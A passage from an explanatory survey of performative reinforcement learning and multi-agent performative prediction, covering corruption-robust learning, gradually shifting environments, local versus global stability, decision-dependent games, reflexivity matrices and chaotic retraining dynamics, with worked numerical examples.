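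The paper also bounds how sensitive an environment of softmax followers can be. The bound grows in proportion to the softmax parameter, which is consistent with the failure at 200 in the grid. When several followers coordinate, the bound grows exponentially with the number of followers.

The theory does not yet cover neural networks. With general function approximation, a stable policy may not exist, and Mandal and Radanović suggest that learners may have to settle for one that is only locally stable.

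### Corrupted records

Fake accounts can feed a recommender false clicks. In a feedback loop, these records distort the next policy and, through it, the next environment. In *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025) let an adversary replace the reward and next state in a fraction of the records with any values, so a single extreme reward can badly distort an ordinary average.

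Their learner solves the same game between frequencies and prices, but it estimates each entry of the slopes for the frequencies by taking the median and averaging the values closest to it. The share of values it discards matches the corrupted fraction, so that fraction, or a bound on it, must be known in advance. Retraining then comes within a certain distance of a stable policy, and the part of that distance due to corruption grows with the square root of the corrupted fraction.

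An experiment tested the method in an 8×8 grid where a cell gives less reward the more often the policy visits it. With 1% of the records corrupted, ordinary averaging made the policy oscillate, and the oscillations grew with the size of the false rewards. The robust version was almost unaffected by their size. Both versions performed worse when a larger fraction of the records was corrupted.

The experiment used γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.001, but the theorem would require a λ of roughly ten trillion. Transitions in this grid also don't respond to the policy, so the experiment doesn't test the harder part of the problem, where they do.

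### Continuous control

A thermostat or a trading strategy deals with quantities that vary continuously, so a list of states doesn't suit it. Cai, Han and Cao (2024), in *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, study systems in which the next state is

x(t+1) = (F + Δ(t))x(t) + Hu(t) + w(t).

Here u is the control action, w is outside noise, and the matrices F and H are fixed. The random matrix Δ(t) changes how the current state affects the next, and its distribution depends on the deployed policy. In the paper's example, a famous investor's strategy changes how other investors behave, and therefore how prices move.

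The timing of influence now matters as well as its total amount, because a change in the dynamics at one step affects every later state. Early sensitivity therefore does the most damage. Cai and colleagues prove that a unique stable controller exists if a weighted sum of the sensitivities over the whole period is small enough, where each weight reflects how the sensitivity at that step propagates.

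The weights depend on whether disturbances die out. If the state shrinks by a tenth at each step, 12% of a disturbance is left after 20 steps, and it is enough for the plain sum of the sensitivities to be small. If the state grows by a tenth at each step, the disturbance is almost seven times its original size after 20 steps, and the condition requires earlier sensitivities to be smaller. Under the same condition, a learner that updates its controller by stochastic gradient steps approaches the stable controller, and the average squared distance between the two falls as 1/N, where N is the number of updates.

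In this model, deploying a policy can change how variable the dynamics are, but the average of Δ(t) stays at zero. The model therefore doesn't cover an investor whose followers steadily push prices in one direction, because that would change the average.

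## What if the environment adapts slowly, or jumps?

The results on retraining policies assumed that the environment finishes reacting before the next retraining. They usually also assumed that a small change in the policy changes the environment only a little. Readers of a news site may violate the first assumption because they take weeks to change their habits. The followers in the grid came close to violating the second when their softmax parameter was 200.

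### Environments that change gradually

Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, let each round's rewards and transition probabilities depend on the deployed policy and on the previous round's environment. Two numbers bound this dependence. The sensitivity ε limits how far the environment moves per unit of change in the occupancy measure. The carry-over ρ limits how much of a difference between two environments remains after a round in which both face the same policy:

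new environment gap ≤ ε × policy gap + ρ × old environment gap.

Brown and colleagues used a single number for both ρ and ε, but the two can differ. If only a tenth of readers respond each round, ρ is 0.9, while ε is a tenth of what it would be if everyone responded at once. If ρ is below 1, the policy's long-run influence is at most ε/(1 − ρ).

The learner can retrain every round, or hold each policy for several rounds and train on the last round. Waiting seems better under Rank and colleagues' theorems. Suppose retraining on two environments a distance e apart gives occupancy measures at most Ce/λ apart, where λ is the penalty weight and C grows with the number of states and the horizon. Retraining every round then requires λ to exceed about C/(1 − ρ), while waiting requires only 2εC/(1 − ρ). At ε = 0.01 the second threshold is 50 times lower, which helps because a larger penalty can reduce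 reward more.

However, the difference comes from the proof, not from the schedules. Let e(t) be the distance between the environment in round t and the stable one. Retraining gives a policy at most Ce(t)/λ from the stable policy, so

e(t+1) ≤ (ρ + εC/λ) × e(t).

This shrinks whenever λ exceeds εC/(1 − ρ), which is half the value required by the theorem for waiting. Rank and colleagues' proof for retraining every round adds the policy gap and the environment gap with equal weight. The bound therefore doesn't account for how little a policy error matters when the environment responds weakly to it.

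Waiting does reduce the number of retrainings. Let x = εC/(λ(1 − ρ)), the most that the error can be multiplied by if the environment settles completely between retrainings. Holding each policy for k rounds gives a factor of at most ρᵏ + (1 − ρᵏ)x. For ρ = 0.9 and x = 0.5:

| Rounds each policy is held | Error factor per retraining | Retrainings to cut the error a hundredfold | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
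| 1 | 0.95 | 90 | 90 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 12 | 120 |
| 30 | 0.52 | 8 | 240 |

As with predictive models, waiting saves retrainings but takes more rounds. Rank and colleagues' bounds show a larger saving when the learner knows each environment exactly than when it has only records. With 64 states, four actions, ρ = γ = 0.9 and a target distance of 0.01, the bounds for exact knowledge guarantee convergence within about 170 retrainings without waiting and 8 with it. For learners that have only records, the bounds are about 340 and 300.

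Under those bounds, a learner that retrains every round also needs 1/(1 − ρ)⁴ times as many records per round (10,000 times at ρ = 0.9), if both learners use the same λ. This difference, too, comes from the proof. If sampling error shifts each retrained policy by at most s, then by the argument above the policy ends up within s/(1 − x) of the stable one under either schedule.

### Pooling records while waiting

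A learner that waits and then trains only on the last round discards the records from earlier rounds. Rank and colleagues' new algorithm keeps them, but takes v times as many from each round as from the one before. With three rounds and v = 1.1, the shares are 30%, 33% and 37%, so the last round has to supply only 37% of the records instead of all of them.

Earlier records are out of date because the learner collected them while the environment was still adjusting. The theorem therefore requires v to exceed 1/ρ. The environment's distance from its resting state shrinks by a factor of ρ each round, and this condition makes the weights grow faster than the distance shrinks, so most of the error in the pooled data comes from the last few rounds. At ρ = 0.95 and v = 1.1, the bound on the pooled data's distance from the resting environment is at most 2.1 times the bound for the last round alone.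 After a long wait, no round has to supply more than about 9% of the pooled data.

The saving is greatest when the environment changes slowly, because v can then be close to 1. In a fast-changing environment, v has to be large, and nearly all the records come from the last round anyway. Both forms of waiting also require a stronger overlap assumption than retraining every round. The deployed policy has to keep visiting the states and actions needed for the next policy, even as the environment changes during the wait.

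Rank and colleagues compared the three methods in a one-follower version of Mandal and colleagues' grid. In each round, the follower's new policy is a weighted average of a softmax reply to the learner (weight w) and its own previous policy (weight 1 − w). A larger w therefore means a more responsive environment, although the paper states the opposite in one sentence. They ran 20 trials with 1,000 journeys per round, λ = 0.1, a waiting time of three rounds and v = 1.1.

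The pooled learner settled fastest at both w = 0.5 and w = 0.15, even though it retrained only a third as often as the learner that retrained every round. Its results also varied less between trials. Changing the waiting time or v made little difference. All three learners ended up with similar rewards.

The pooled learner also did best at w = 0.85 and 0.95. This surprised Rank and colleagues, because at those values the follower keeps little of its previous policy, so waiting should not help. They suggest that the pooled learner benefited from having more data. With these settings, it could use about 2.7 times as many records per retraining as the other two learners. The theorem can't explain the result, because ρ is 1 − w in this grid and v = 1.1 is below 1/ρ at all four values of w.

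The experiment doesn't show that a learner has to wait to benefit from pooling, because no learner retrained every round on the last three rounds of records. The measure of convergence also favours low noise. It is the distance between a learner's current occupancy measure and the average of the last ten in the same run, so a policy that keeps fluctuating because of small samples scores badly even if it fluctuates around the stable policy.

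### Two kinds of stability

An environment that jumps has no finite sensitivity. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* avoids this problem for predictive models by mixing them. Mandal (2026) tries the same with policies in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, where the learner draws a policy at random for each episode. The result depends on how "stable" is defined.

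Suppose a rival policy competes with the deployed policy in the environment that the deployed policy produced. In each state, the rival's *gain* is the extra reward from choosing its action once and then going back to the deployed policy. A standard identity adds these gains up:

rival's reward − deployed policy's reward = (1/(1 − γ)) × sum over states of (rival's share of visits × rival's gain there).

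A mixture is *globally stable* if no rival has a positive total on average over the mixture. This applies the earlier definition of a stable mixture to policies. A mixture is *locally stable* if the same holds when the total is computed with the deployed policy's visits instead of the rival's. Roughly, this means that no small change to the policy would help.

The two definitions agree for a single policy that visits every state, because a policy that no action can improve in any state is already the best one for its environment. They can differ for mixtures of policies.

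### The survival chain

Mandal separates the two with an example that the AI model Fable 5 generated. Here is a version with concrete numbers. A courier passes ten junctions and turns left or right at each. The same side is safe at all ten junctions, and each turn to the other side has a 20% chance of ending the journey. The courier earns a reward only for completing the journey. The environment reacts to the courier's policy, and the safe side becomes whichever one gives that policy the lower chance of finishing.

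If the courier always turns left, the right side is safe, and the courier completes 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of journeys. The best single policy is to toss a fair coin at every junction. The courier then gets past each junction with probability 0.9 and completes 35% of journeys.

An equal mixture of two policies, one that turns left very slightly more often than right and one that does the reverse, makes each side safe half the time. Turning left at one junction, instead of tossing the coin, succeeds there with probability 1 when left is safe and 0.8 when it isn't. The average is 0.9, the same as for the coin, so no change at a single junction helps. The local gap, the most that any rival gains by the local measure, falls to zero as the two policies approach a fair coin.

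But a rival that always turns left completes every journey when left is safe and 11% of journeys when it isn't. It completes 55% on average, compared with the mixture's 35%. The rival reaches later junctions mainly when left is safe, but the local measure is calculated as if the rival reached them as often as the mixture does, so it doesn't capture this advantage.

No other mixture of such policies does better. Any policy completes at most 35% of journeys in the environment it produces. In either environment, the completion rates of always turning left and always turning right average 55%. Whatever the mixture, at least one of these two rivals therefore beats it by 20 percentage points or more. The problem grows with the length of the route:

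| Junctions | Best completion rate for a deployed policy | Average for the two one-sided rivals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.820 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.664 | 0.073 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.554 | 0.205 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.506 | 0.384 |

With a single junction, the two kinds of stability coincide.

### Why local stability needs no assumptions

Mandal's algorithm for local stability runs a separate no-regret method, called Hedge, in every state. It starts with equal probabilities for all actions. After each round, it multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of

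step size × share of visits to the state × value of the action,

and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Hedge has low regret for any sequence of values, even one that reacts to the policy. Because the algorithm weights each state by the deployed policy's own visits, as the local measure does, adding up the regret over all states bounds the local gap directly. After T rounds, a mixture of all the policies has a local gap of at most

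√(S ln A/(2T))/(1 − γ)²,

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions.

The guarantee holds no matter how abruptly the environment responds, but convergence can be slow. With 64 states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and a total reward of at most 10, it takes about 440,000 deployments to bring the bound down to 1.

A learner that estimates the values from samples also needs to start trajectories from states and actions it chooses, in the environment that the current policy produced. A simulator allows this, but a recommender can't return a reader to last week's mood to try a different story. Mandal leaves open what happens without such restarts, for instance in the gradually changing environments that Rank and colleagues study.

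### Why global stability has a floor

Global stability weights each state by how often the rival visits it, which changes with the environment. Low regret in a state means the rival's average gain there is small when every round counts equally. But the rival may visit the state mostly in rounds when its action works well, as in the courier example, and its total gain can then be large.

The problem shrinks if transitions can't move far. Let ω be the largest total difference between the transition probabilities under any policy and some fixed reference set, for any one state and action. Within that range, the environment may jump as it likes. A rival's visit frequencies then differ from those under the reference transitions by at most γω/(1 − γ) in total. Mandal splits the rival's gain into a part with fixed weights, which Hedge makes small, and a remainder due to the changing visits. With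 a version of Hedge that leaves out the visit weights, the global gap is at most

√(ln A/(2T))/(1 − γ)² + γω/(1 − γ)³.

The first term vanishes with time, leaving the second. If only rewards respond to the policy, ω is zero and the mixture approaches global stability, however abrupt the response. Otherwise the bound is weak. At γ = 0.9 the second term is 900ω, while total reward is at most 10, so the guarantee is informative only if ω is below about 0.011, which means the policy can change the next state in fewer than about one move in 180.

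Mandal uses an example with a single choice among many actions to show that this floor is not just a weakness of the proof. Every action but one leads to a rewarding state half the time. The exception, which is hidden from the learner, does so with probability ½ + ω/2 if the policy plays it less than half the time and ½ − ω/2 otherwise. A learner with too few journeys can't identify the hidden action, and for some choice of that action the expected gap is at least γω/(8(1 − γ)). Both bounds are proportional to ω, but they differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² if we ignore the constant 8. At γ = 0.9, that factor is 100.

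This lower bound applies only while data are scarce. With 100 actions and ω = 0.1, it covers learners that have seen at most about 400 journeys. The example also involves only one decision, so local and global stability coincide and Hedge would eventually close the gap.

The courier example is better evidence of a permanent floor, because the gap remains even if the learner knows everything about the environment. In this example, ω is the risk of a wrong turn, which is 20%. At γ = 0.9, the gap is about 0.71 on a route that would be worth 3.5 if the courier were certain to complete it. But when the risk is small, the gap shrinks in proportion to ω². These results leave open whether a learner with unlimited data faces a floor proportional to ω.

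Work on reinforcement learning against an adversary has similar results. Jin (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, notes that no-regret learning is impossible if an adversary can choose the transitions freely. The regret of Jin's algorithm grows as √T plus a measure of how adversarial the transitions are. If that measure grows in proportion to T, the bound on average regret again does not fall to zero. Learning is difficult even if the adversary fixes the transitions in advance. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) proves regret bounds for that case under a mixing assumption, but leaves open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve them.

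### Why mixing is enough for predictions but not for policies

When losses are convex, a learner can hedge between two predictive models by deploying the model halfway between them, because its loss on any record is at most the average of their losses. This kind of hedging doesn't work for the courier. The policy halfway between always turning left and always turning right is to toss a coin at every junction. It completes 35% of journeys whichever side is safe, while the two one-sided policies average 55%. Choosing one of those two policies at random before setting out doesn't help either, because the environment reacts to the policy drawn and the courier completes only 11% of journeys.

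Averaging occupancy measures instead of action probabilities solves this problem only when transitions are fixed. When transitions change, a fixed comparison policy has a different occupancy measure in each environment, and the regret bounds for linear rewards no longer apply.

In the courier's case, memory would solve the problem. Suppose the courier tosses a coin once, after setting out, to choose a side, and takes that side at every junction. The environment can react to this policy but not to the result of the toss, so the courier completes 55% of journeys whichever side is safe. If the learner again mixes two policies, this time with coins biased very slightly in opposite directions, no rival does noticeably better. Mandal's policies can't keep to the chosen side in this way because they choose each action from the current state alone. A policy that depends on all its past turns could,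 but the number of possible histories doubles at every junction.

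## When do several learners sharing one population settle?

If two banks lend to the same town and each runs a no-regret algorithm, a result in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* guarantees them a stable mixture of lending rules. To use this mixture, both banks must draw their rules from the same past round. Most banks would rather settle on one rule each, and whether retraining leads them to do so depends on how strongly each bank's rule affects the other's applicants.

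*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) calls this situation a *decision-dependent game*. Learner i deploys a model θ_i, and its data come from a distribution D_i(θ_1, …, θ_n) that depends on all n models. Mapping apps that forecast travel times share a single distribution because all their recommendations affect the same roads. Two ride-hailing platforms have different distributions because each sees only its own demand, but each platform's prices affect the other's demand because customers compare them.

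### Stable and Nash equilibria

In a *stable equilibrium*, each learner's model has the lowest possible loss on the data that all the deployed models together produce, if the learner treats those data as fixed. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no learner can lower its loss by changing its own model, even after the change affects its data. Both definitions hold the rivals' models fixed, so neither describes a learner that predicts how its rivals will react.

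Suppose platform i raises its price by x_i above the usual level. Its demand is 1 − 0.5x_i + cx_j, where c measures how many customers it gains when its rival j raises prices. Its payoff is x_i times demand, minus a penalty of x_i²/2 for changing its price. If both platforms take demand as given, each sets its increase equal to demand, and the stable increase is 1/(1.5 − c). If both account for the customers they drive away, each raises its price by 1/(2 − c) in the Nash equilibrium. If they maximise their combined payoff, each raises its price by 1/(2 − 2c).

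| c | Stable price | Nash price | Best joint price | Payoff, stable | Payoff, Nash | Payoff, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.255 | 0.277 | 0.278 |
| 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.413 | 0.391 | 0.417 |

In the stable equilibrium, each platform ignores both the customers it loses and the customers its rival gains. The first error makes prices too high and the second makes them too low, so they partly cancel. In the Nash equilibrium, each platform accounts for the customers it loses but still ignores those its rival gains. When customers switch readily (c = 0.4), both platforms therefore earn more if neither accounts for its own influence. Narang and colleagues leave open how the two equilibria compare in general.

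### What each equilibrium requires

Suppose each learner's loss depends on its rivals only through the data. Let ε_i bound how far learner i's data move when the models, taken together, move by one unit, and let β_i and μ_i be the smoothness and curvature of its loss. By the slope argument for a single learner, learner i's retrained model moves by at most ε_iβ_i/μ_i times the joint movement. Squaring these bounds and adding them up gives

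new joint distance ≤ √(sum of (ε_iβ_i/μ_i)²) × old joint distance.

If this aggregate measure is below 1, there is exactly one stable equilibrium and retraining converges to it. With one learner, this is the usual condition εβ/μ < 1.

Narang and colleagues' theorem on Nash equilibria is stricter, requiring both an aggregate measure below ½ and a second condition on how the models shift the data. Competing election forecasters meet the second condition if each forecaster affects its own data much more than its rivals do. Together, the two conditions make the game *strongly monotone*, the counterpart of curvature for several learners. Away from the equilibrium, the slopes of the learners' losses then on balance push their models back towards it.

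The Nash theorem does not cover every strongly monotone game. In the pricing example, the aggregate measure is 0.72 at c = 0.1 and 0.91 at c = 0.4. Retraining converges in both cases, and a direct calculation shows that both games are strongly monotone, but the theorem applies to neither.

The methods also differ in what each learner must know. In the table, τ is the permitted squared distance from the equilibrium and d is the total number of parameters. The last column ignores constants.

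| Equilibrium | Method | What each learner needs | Rounds | With d = 10, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stochastic gradient steps | Its own records | 1/τ | 100 |
| Nash | Random trial changes | Its own loss after each change | d²/τ² | 1,000,000 |
| Nash | Gradient steps, influence known | Its records and how its model shifts them | 1/τ | 100 |
| Nash | Gradient steps, influence estimated | Records with and without random changes to the models | d/τ | 1,000 |

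The last two methods assume that the data respond linearly to the models. The last one also needs every learner to keep making random changes to its model, so that each can estimate its influence by comparing records. Narang and colleagues assume that learners can see one another's models, reasoning that the population must see the models to react to them.

They tested the methods on simulated election forecasters and on a simulated ride market built from public data on Uber and Lyft rides at 11 locations in Boston. The ride market simulation assumes that a 50% price rise cuts demand by 75%. In both simulations, learners that had to estimate their influence converged about as fast as learners that knew it. In the ride market, learners that used random trial changes converged more slowly than either. The Nash equilibrium in that market achieved about 90% of the best joint result, and the stable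 equilibrium about 83%.

In another test, platforms ignored some or all of the effects of prices on demand. When one platform ignored all of them, its better-informed rival earned more than in the Nash equilibrium. When a platform accounted for its own price's effect but ignored its rival's, both earned less. The pricing example shows why. At c = 0.4, a platform that ignores all effects charges 1, well above the Nash price of 0.63. That sends customers to the rival, which can then earn 0.49 instead of 0.39. A platform that ignores only its rival's effect charges just 0.5, which takes customers from the rival.

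### Who influences whom

The aggregate measure adds up influence without regard to where it goes. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, keep track of each pair of learners separately. Let a_ij bound how much the slope of learner i's loss changes when learner j's model moves by one unit. Their *reflexivity matrix* Γ has the entries

Γ_ij = a_ij/μ_i,

each of which bounds how far a one-unit move by learner j can shift learner i's next retrained model. The diagonal entries describe a learner's influence on itself.

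To see when retraining converges, run the loop from two different starting points and let g_i be the gap between learner i's models in the two runs. After one round,

new g_i ≤ Γ_i1 g_1 + Γ_i2 g_2 + … + Γ_in g_n.

After t rounds, the gaps are at most Γᵗ times the original ones. Each multiplication by Γ eventually scales this bound by the *spectral radius* of Γ, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If the spectral radius is below 1, the gaps shrink to zero.

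To prove that an equilibrium exists, Mahrous and Di Pietro give each learner i a positive weight q_i. Perron–Frobenius theory, which concerns matrices without negative entries, guarantees weights and a number α below 1 such that Γ_i1 q_1 + … + Γ_in q_n is at most αq_i for every learner. If every gap is at most m times the learner's weight, then after one round every gap is at most αm times that weight. Retraining is therefore a contraction, and the fixed-point theorem for contractions gives a unique stable equilibrium.

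Suppose four learners form a ring in which each influences only the next, with strength 0.6. An error of 1 in the first learner's model causes an error of 0.6 in the second's, then 0.36 in the third's, 0.216 in the fourth's and 0.13 when it returns to the first. The spectral radius is 0.6, so retraining converges. The aggregate measure is √(4 × 0.6²) = 1.2, which is too large to guarantee convergence. It is larger because it allows for a joint movement that affects all four learners at full strength, whereas each learner in the ring directly affects only one other.

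Other arrangements of four links with strength 0.6 have the same aggregate measure but behave very differently.

| Links | Spectral radius | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1→2, 2→3, 3→4, 1→3 (no loops) | 0 | settles within 4 rounds |
| 1→2, 2→3, 3→4, 4→1 (ring) | 0.6 | converges |
| 1→2, 2→1, 1→3, 3→1 (hub) | 0.85 | converges slowly |
| 1→1, 1→2, 2→1, 2→2 (closed pair) | 1.2 | can diverge |

Even a very strong link can be harmless if the influence weakens as it passes back through the other links. In a ring, the spectral radius is the geometric mean of the link strengths. Raising one of the four links from 0.6 to 3 increases the radius to only 0.90, while the aggregate measure rises to 3.2.

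Errors can still grow large temporarily when the radius is below 1. Suppose two learners each influence themselves with strength 0.5, and the first also influences the second with strength 5. The radius is 0.5, but if the loop is linear, an initial error of 1 in the first model produces an error of 5 in the second, which first falls below 1 in the sixth round. Mahrous and Di Pietro found similar temporary growth in a simulation with 100 learners.

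### Above the threshold

In a linear loop where all influence is positive, retraining diverges from almost every starting point once the spectral radius of Γ exceeds 1. With mixed signs, retraining may still converge at a radius above 1, because Γ records only the size of each influence, not its sign. For example, if a higher prediction by the first learner in the closed pair lowers the second's outcome, the models spiral inwards and the error shrinks by a factor of 0.85 each round, although the radius of Γ is still 1.2. Convergence also depends on how fast the learners update. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, prove that learners predicting the same outcome can behave chaotically if they update too fast.

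Mahrous and Di Pietro also ask whether learners could do better above the threshold with a method other than retraining. They construct a noisy linear system with spectral radius 1 + s in which the learners know everything except whether one constant is Δ or −Δ. The two possibilities have equilibria far apart, so acting on the wrong one leads to a large loss. Whatever method the learners use, their expected excess loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even if they pool all their observations.

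This result covers only specially constructed systems and at most 1/(2s) rounds, which is 50 rounds at a radius of 1.01 and a single round at 1.5. The noise has variance 8Δ²/s, enough to keep the learners from determining the sign of the constant for about that many rounds. The same proof works just below the threshold, at a radius of 1 − s with the same noise. The two equilibria are as far apart there as at 1 + s, and the learners lose at least as much. The guarantee below the threshold looks better only because it assumes that learners retrain without noise. The theorem therefore shows that noise can make an equilibrium hard to find near the threshold, but not that crossing the threshold makes learning impossible.

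Learners above the threshold can each add a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. A penalty of strength λ changes Γ_ij to a_ij/(μ_i + λ). For the closed pair with μ = 1, setting λ = 0.5 lowers the radius from 1.2 to 0.8, but the penalty generally also moves the equilibrium.

Learners would first have to know the matrix, and nobody has measured one for a real market. Each entry concerns how one learner's data would change if another deployed a different model. A bank can't work that out from past records, because a recession could change its rival's rule and its own applicants at the same time.

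### Learners that share parameters

In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction with Greedy Deployment and Consensus Seeking Agents*, Li, Yau and Wai (2022) consider regional email servers that cooperate to learn a common spam filter. Each server's users react only to that server's filter, and some groups of users react more strongly than others.

If the servers retrained separately, each would need its own εβ/μ below 1. If they agree on a common model, this condition only has to hold for their average sensitivity. Li and colleagues show that retraining can diverge above that limit.

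In the straight-line loop, agreeing on a common model can make retraining converge but leave the prediction wrong for every population. Suppose the outcomes in two populations are 1 + 1.2θ and 1 + 0.4θ. A learner that retrained on the first population alone would diverge. With a common model, the average feedback strength is 0.8, so retraining converges to a prediction of 5. The outcomes are then 7 and 3, so the prediction is wrong by 2 for both populations. The second learner would have predicted its own outcome exactly if it had worked alone.

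The servers don't need a central coordinator. In each round, a server does the following:

1. It deploys its current filter and draws one record from its own users.
2. It averages its parameters with those of its neighbours in the network.
3. It takes a gradient step based on the new record.

With step sizes that decrease suitably, the squared distance between the servers' average model and the stable model falls as 1/t, and the squared disagreement among the servers falls as 1/t². A poorly connected network or very different user groups slow convergence only at first. In the long run, most of the error comes from sampling noise, and doubling the number of servers halves it.

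Li and colleagues simulated 25 learners connected in a ring. The theoretical limit on the learners' average sensitivity was 1, and they converged at 0.9 and diverged at 1.01. A learner with a sensitivity of 1.01 also diverged when disconnected from the others. Li and colleagues then simulated 25 servers training filters on real emails, whose features they shifted according to an assumed user response. Accuracy fell as the assumed response grew stronger, but the filters still did better than one trained on the unshifted emails.

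Sharing can be partial, and learners can also influence one another's users. *Network Effects in Performative Prediction Games* (Wang, Yau and Wai, 2023) models both, with one network for cooperation and another for influence on the data, and gives sufficient conditions for stable and Nash equilibria to exist. Partial sharing may be enough for stability. In the example with feedback strengths of 1.2 and 0.4, if each learner retrains and then replaces part of its model with the other's, the loop converges when that part is more than about 19% but still diverges at 10%.

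### Policies in a shared environment

In a *Markov game*, several reinforcement learners act in a shared environment, and the next state and each learner's rewards depend on what they all do. In a performative Markov game, the rewards and transition probabilities also change with the policies the learners deploy. For example, delivery companies in one city affect one another's journeys directly, but their policies may also change how residents drive.

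Mandal extends the per-state Hedge algorithm to this setting. Each player runs it separately, using the values of its own actions and how often the group visits each state. One round is then chosen at random, and all players use their policies from that round. A player's local gap is what it could gain from small changes to its policy. The bound on this gap is the same as for a single learner with the same number of actions, however abruptly the environment responds. It doesn't grow with the number of combinations of the players' actions, which exceeds a million for ten players with four actions each.

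Global stability, which also rules out gains from large changes, becomes harder to reach even if the environment never responds. Mandal shows this by adding an opponent to the courier example. The opponent decides which side is safe at each junction and earns a reward if the courier fails. Suppose the courier always chooses a side by tossing a fair coin, while the opponent makes the left side safe throughout half the journeys and the right side safe throughout the rest. As before, no small change helps the courier, but always turning left would raise the completion rate from 35% to 55%.

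This example is less damaging than the original because it has a globally stable choice, whereas the original had no globally stable mixture. The opponent could also toss a coin at every junction. Every turn would then succeed 90% of the time whatever the courier did, and neither player could gain by switching. However, a method that checks only for local stability may miss this choice.

Mandal obtains a global guarantee for *potential games*. In these games, when one player alone changes its policy, a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as that player's reward. The simplest case is a team whose members all receive the same reward. According to Mandal, *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj and colleagues, 2025) began the study of independent learners in potential games whose environment responds to them.

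In Mandal's version, each player repeatedly takes a gradient step on its own policy. Every player thereby raises the same potential, although the potential itself shifts as the environment responds. After enough rounds, the global gap is at most

8κε√(2Sn),

where S is the number of states, n is the number of players and ε bounds how much the potential shifts per unit of change in the policies. The factor κ, which is at least 1, measures how much more often a player could visit some state by switching policy. The gap approaches zero if the environment doesn't respond. Otherwise a floor remains in the bound, and smaller steps don't remove it.

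With two players, 64 states and γ = 0.9, the bound is at least 128ε. Total reward is at most 10, so even in the best case of κ = 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.08. The players must also know their gradients exactly. Mandal leaves open whether they could learn from samples, and whether weaker conditions than a potential would be enough for global stability.

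## When do learners oscillate or become chaotic?

Mahrous and Di Pietro's reflexivity matrix can guarantee that retraining converges, but it doesn't describe what happens when the guarantee fails. In the straight-line loop, a learner that overshoots badly enough swings wider every round, without limit. Many real models have limits, such as weights that can't be negative, so the swings must eventually stop growing. They may then repeat, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* lists oscillation among the risks of continued retraining. Piliouras and Yu proved that the swings may also continue without ever repeating.

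### A weight that overshoots

In this model, several learners predict one outcome from the same features, like hedge funds forecasting a price from economic data. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the features, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Predictions are self-defeating in proportion to each learner's influence, such as a fund's capital. L is the total influence of all the learners.

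The learners use *exponentiated gradient* updates, which adjust weights the way Hedge adjusts action probabilities. Each round, a learner multiplies every weight by exp(−η × slope) and then rescales the weights, where η is the learning rate and the slope is how fast the learner's loss rises with that weight. The multiplier is always positive, so the weights never reach zero.

The paper's simulation has two independent features with variances 3 and 7. Let p be the weight on the first. If all learners use the same p, the slopes of the squared error are 6(1 + L)p for the first weight and 14(1 + L)(1 − p) for the second. Their difference is 20(1 + L)(p − 0.7), so the update is

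p(t+1) = p / (p + (1 − p)exp(s(p − p*))), with p* = 0.7 and s = 20η(1 + L).

The stable weight p* favours the less variable feature. Stable weights are also optimal in this model, so converging to them would not worsen the learners' performance.

The update is simpler in terms of the log-odds, u = ln(p/(1 − p)):

u(t+1) = u(t) − s(p(t) − p*).

A weight that is too high falls, and s determines how far. At s = 12, a weight of 0.8 falls to 0.55, so it goes from 0.1 too high to 0.15 too low.

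### From overshoot to chaos

Near the stable weight, a small change in u changes p by p*(1 − p*) times as much. Each round therefore multiplies a small error by

1 − s·p*(1 − p*) = 1 − 0.21s.

This multiplier falls below −1 when s exceeds about 9.5. At η = 0.05, s equals 1 + L, so the stable weight becomes unstable when L exceeds about 8.5. Full retraining on the latest data would already fail to converge above L = 1, so small steps allow much stronger influence before learning becomes unstable. The table shows the effect of stronger influence with η held at 0.05. The last column compares the average squared error with its level at the stable weight.

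| s | L | Multiplier | Long-run weights | Extra squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.7, approached steadily | none |
| 8 | 7 | −0.68 | 0.7, approached from alternating sides | none |
| 12 | 11 | −1.52 | 0.46, 0.94 | 27% |
| 13.3 | 12.3 | −1.79 | 0.38, 0.98, 0.52, 0.93 | 31% |
| 15 | 14 | −2.15 | no repeating pattern | about a third |
| 18 | 17 | −2.78 | 0.18, 1.00, 0.92 | 65% |

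Just past the threshold, the weight alternates between two values. When s reaches about 12.9, that cycle also becomes unstable and a cycle of four values replaces it. The cycle length keeps doubling, after smaller and smaller increases in s, until the weight no longer settles into a regular cycle. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) reports the same sequence among commuters who choose between two roads, and their choices follow the same equation.

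Piliouras and Yu's chaotic simulation has L = 14 and starts at p = 0.2. The next weights are 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96, 0.34, 0.99 and 0.59. They keep swinging between high and low, but the size of the swings follows no pattern. A second run that starts at 0.201 stays within 0.015 of the first for 12 rounds, but by round 19 the two weights are 0.30 and 0.56.

When the weight p is around 0.7, the update more than doubles small differences, which keeps p from settling. When p is close to 1, even a large change in the log-odds barely moves it, so big overshoots end up close together and p stays within bounds.

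Piliouras and Yu also ran the simulation with gradients estimated from small samples, and the irregular swings persisted. That is weaker evidence of chaos, because noise alone makes a path irregular.

### Why a cycle of three implies chaos

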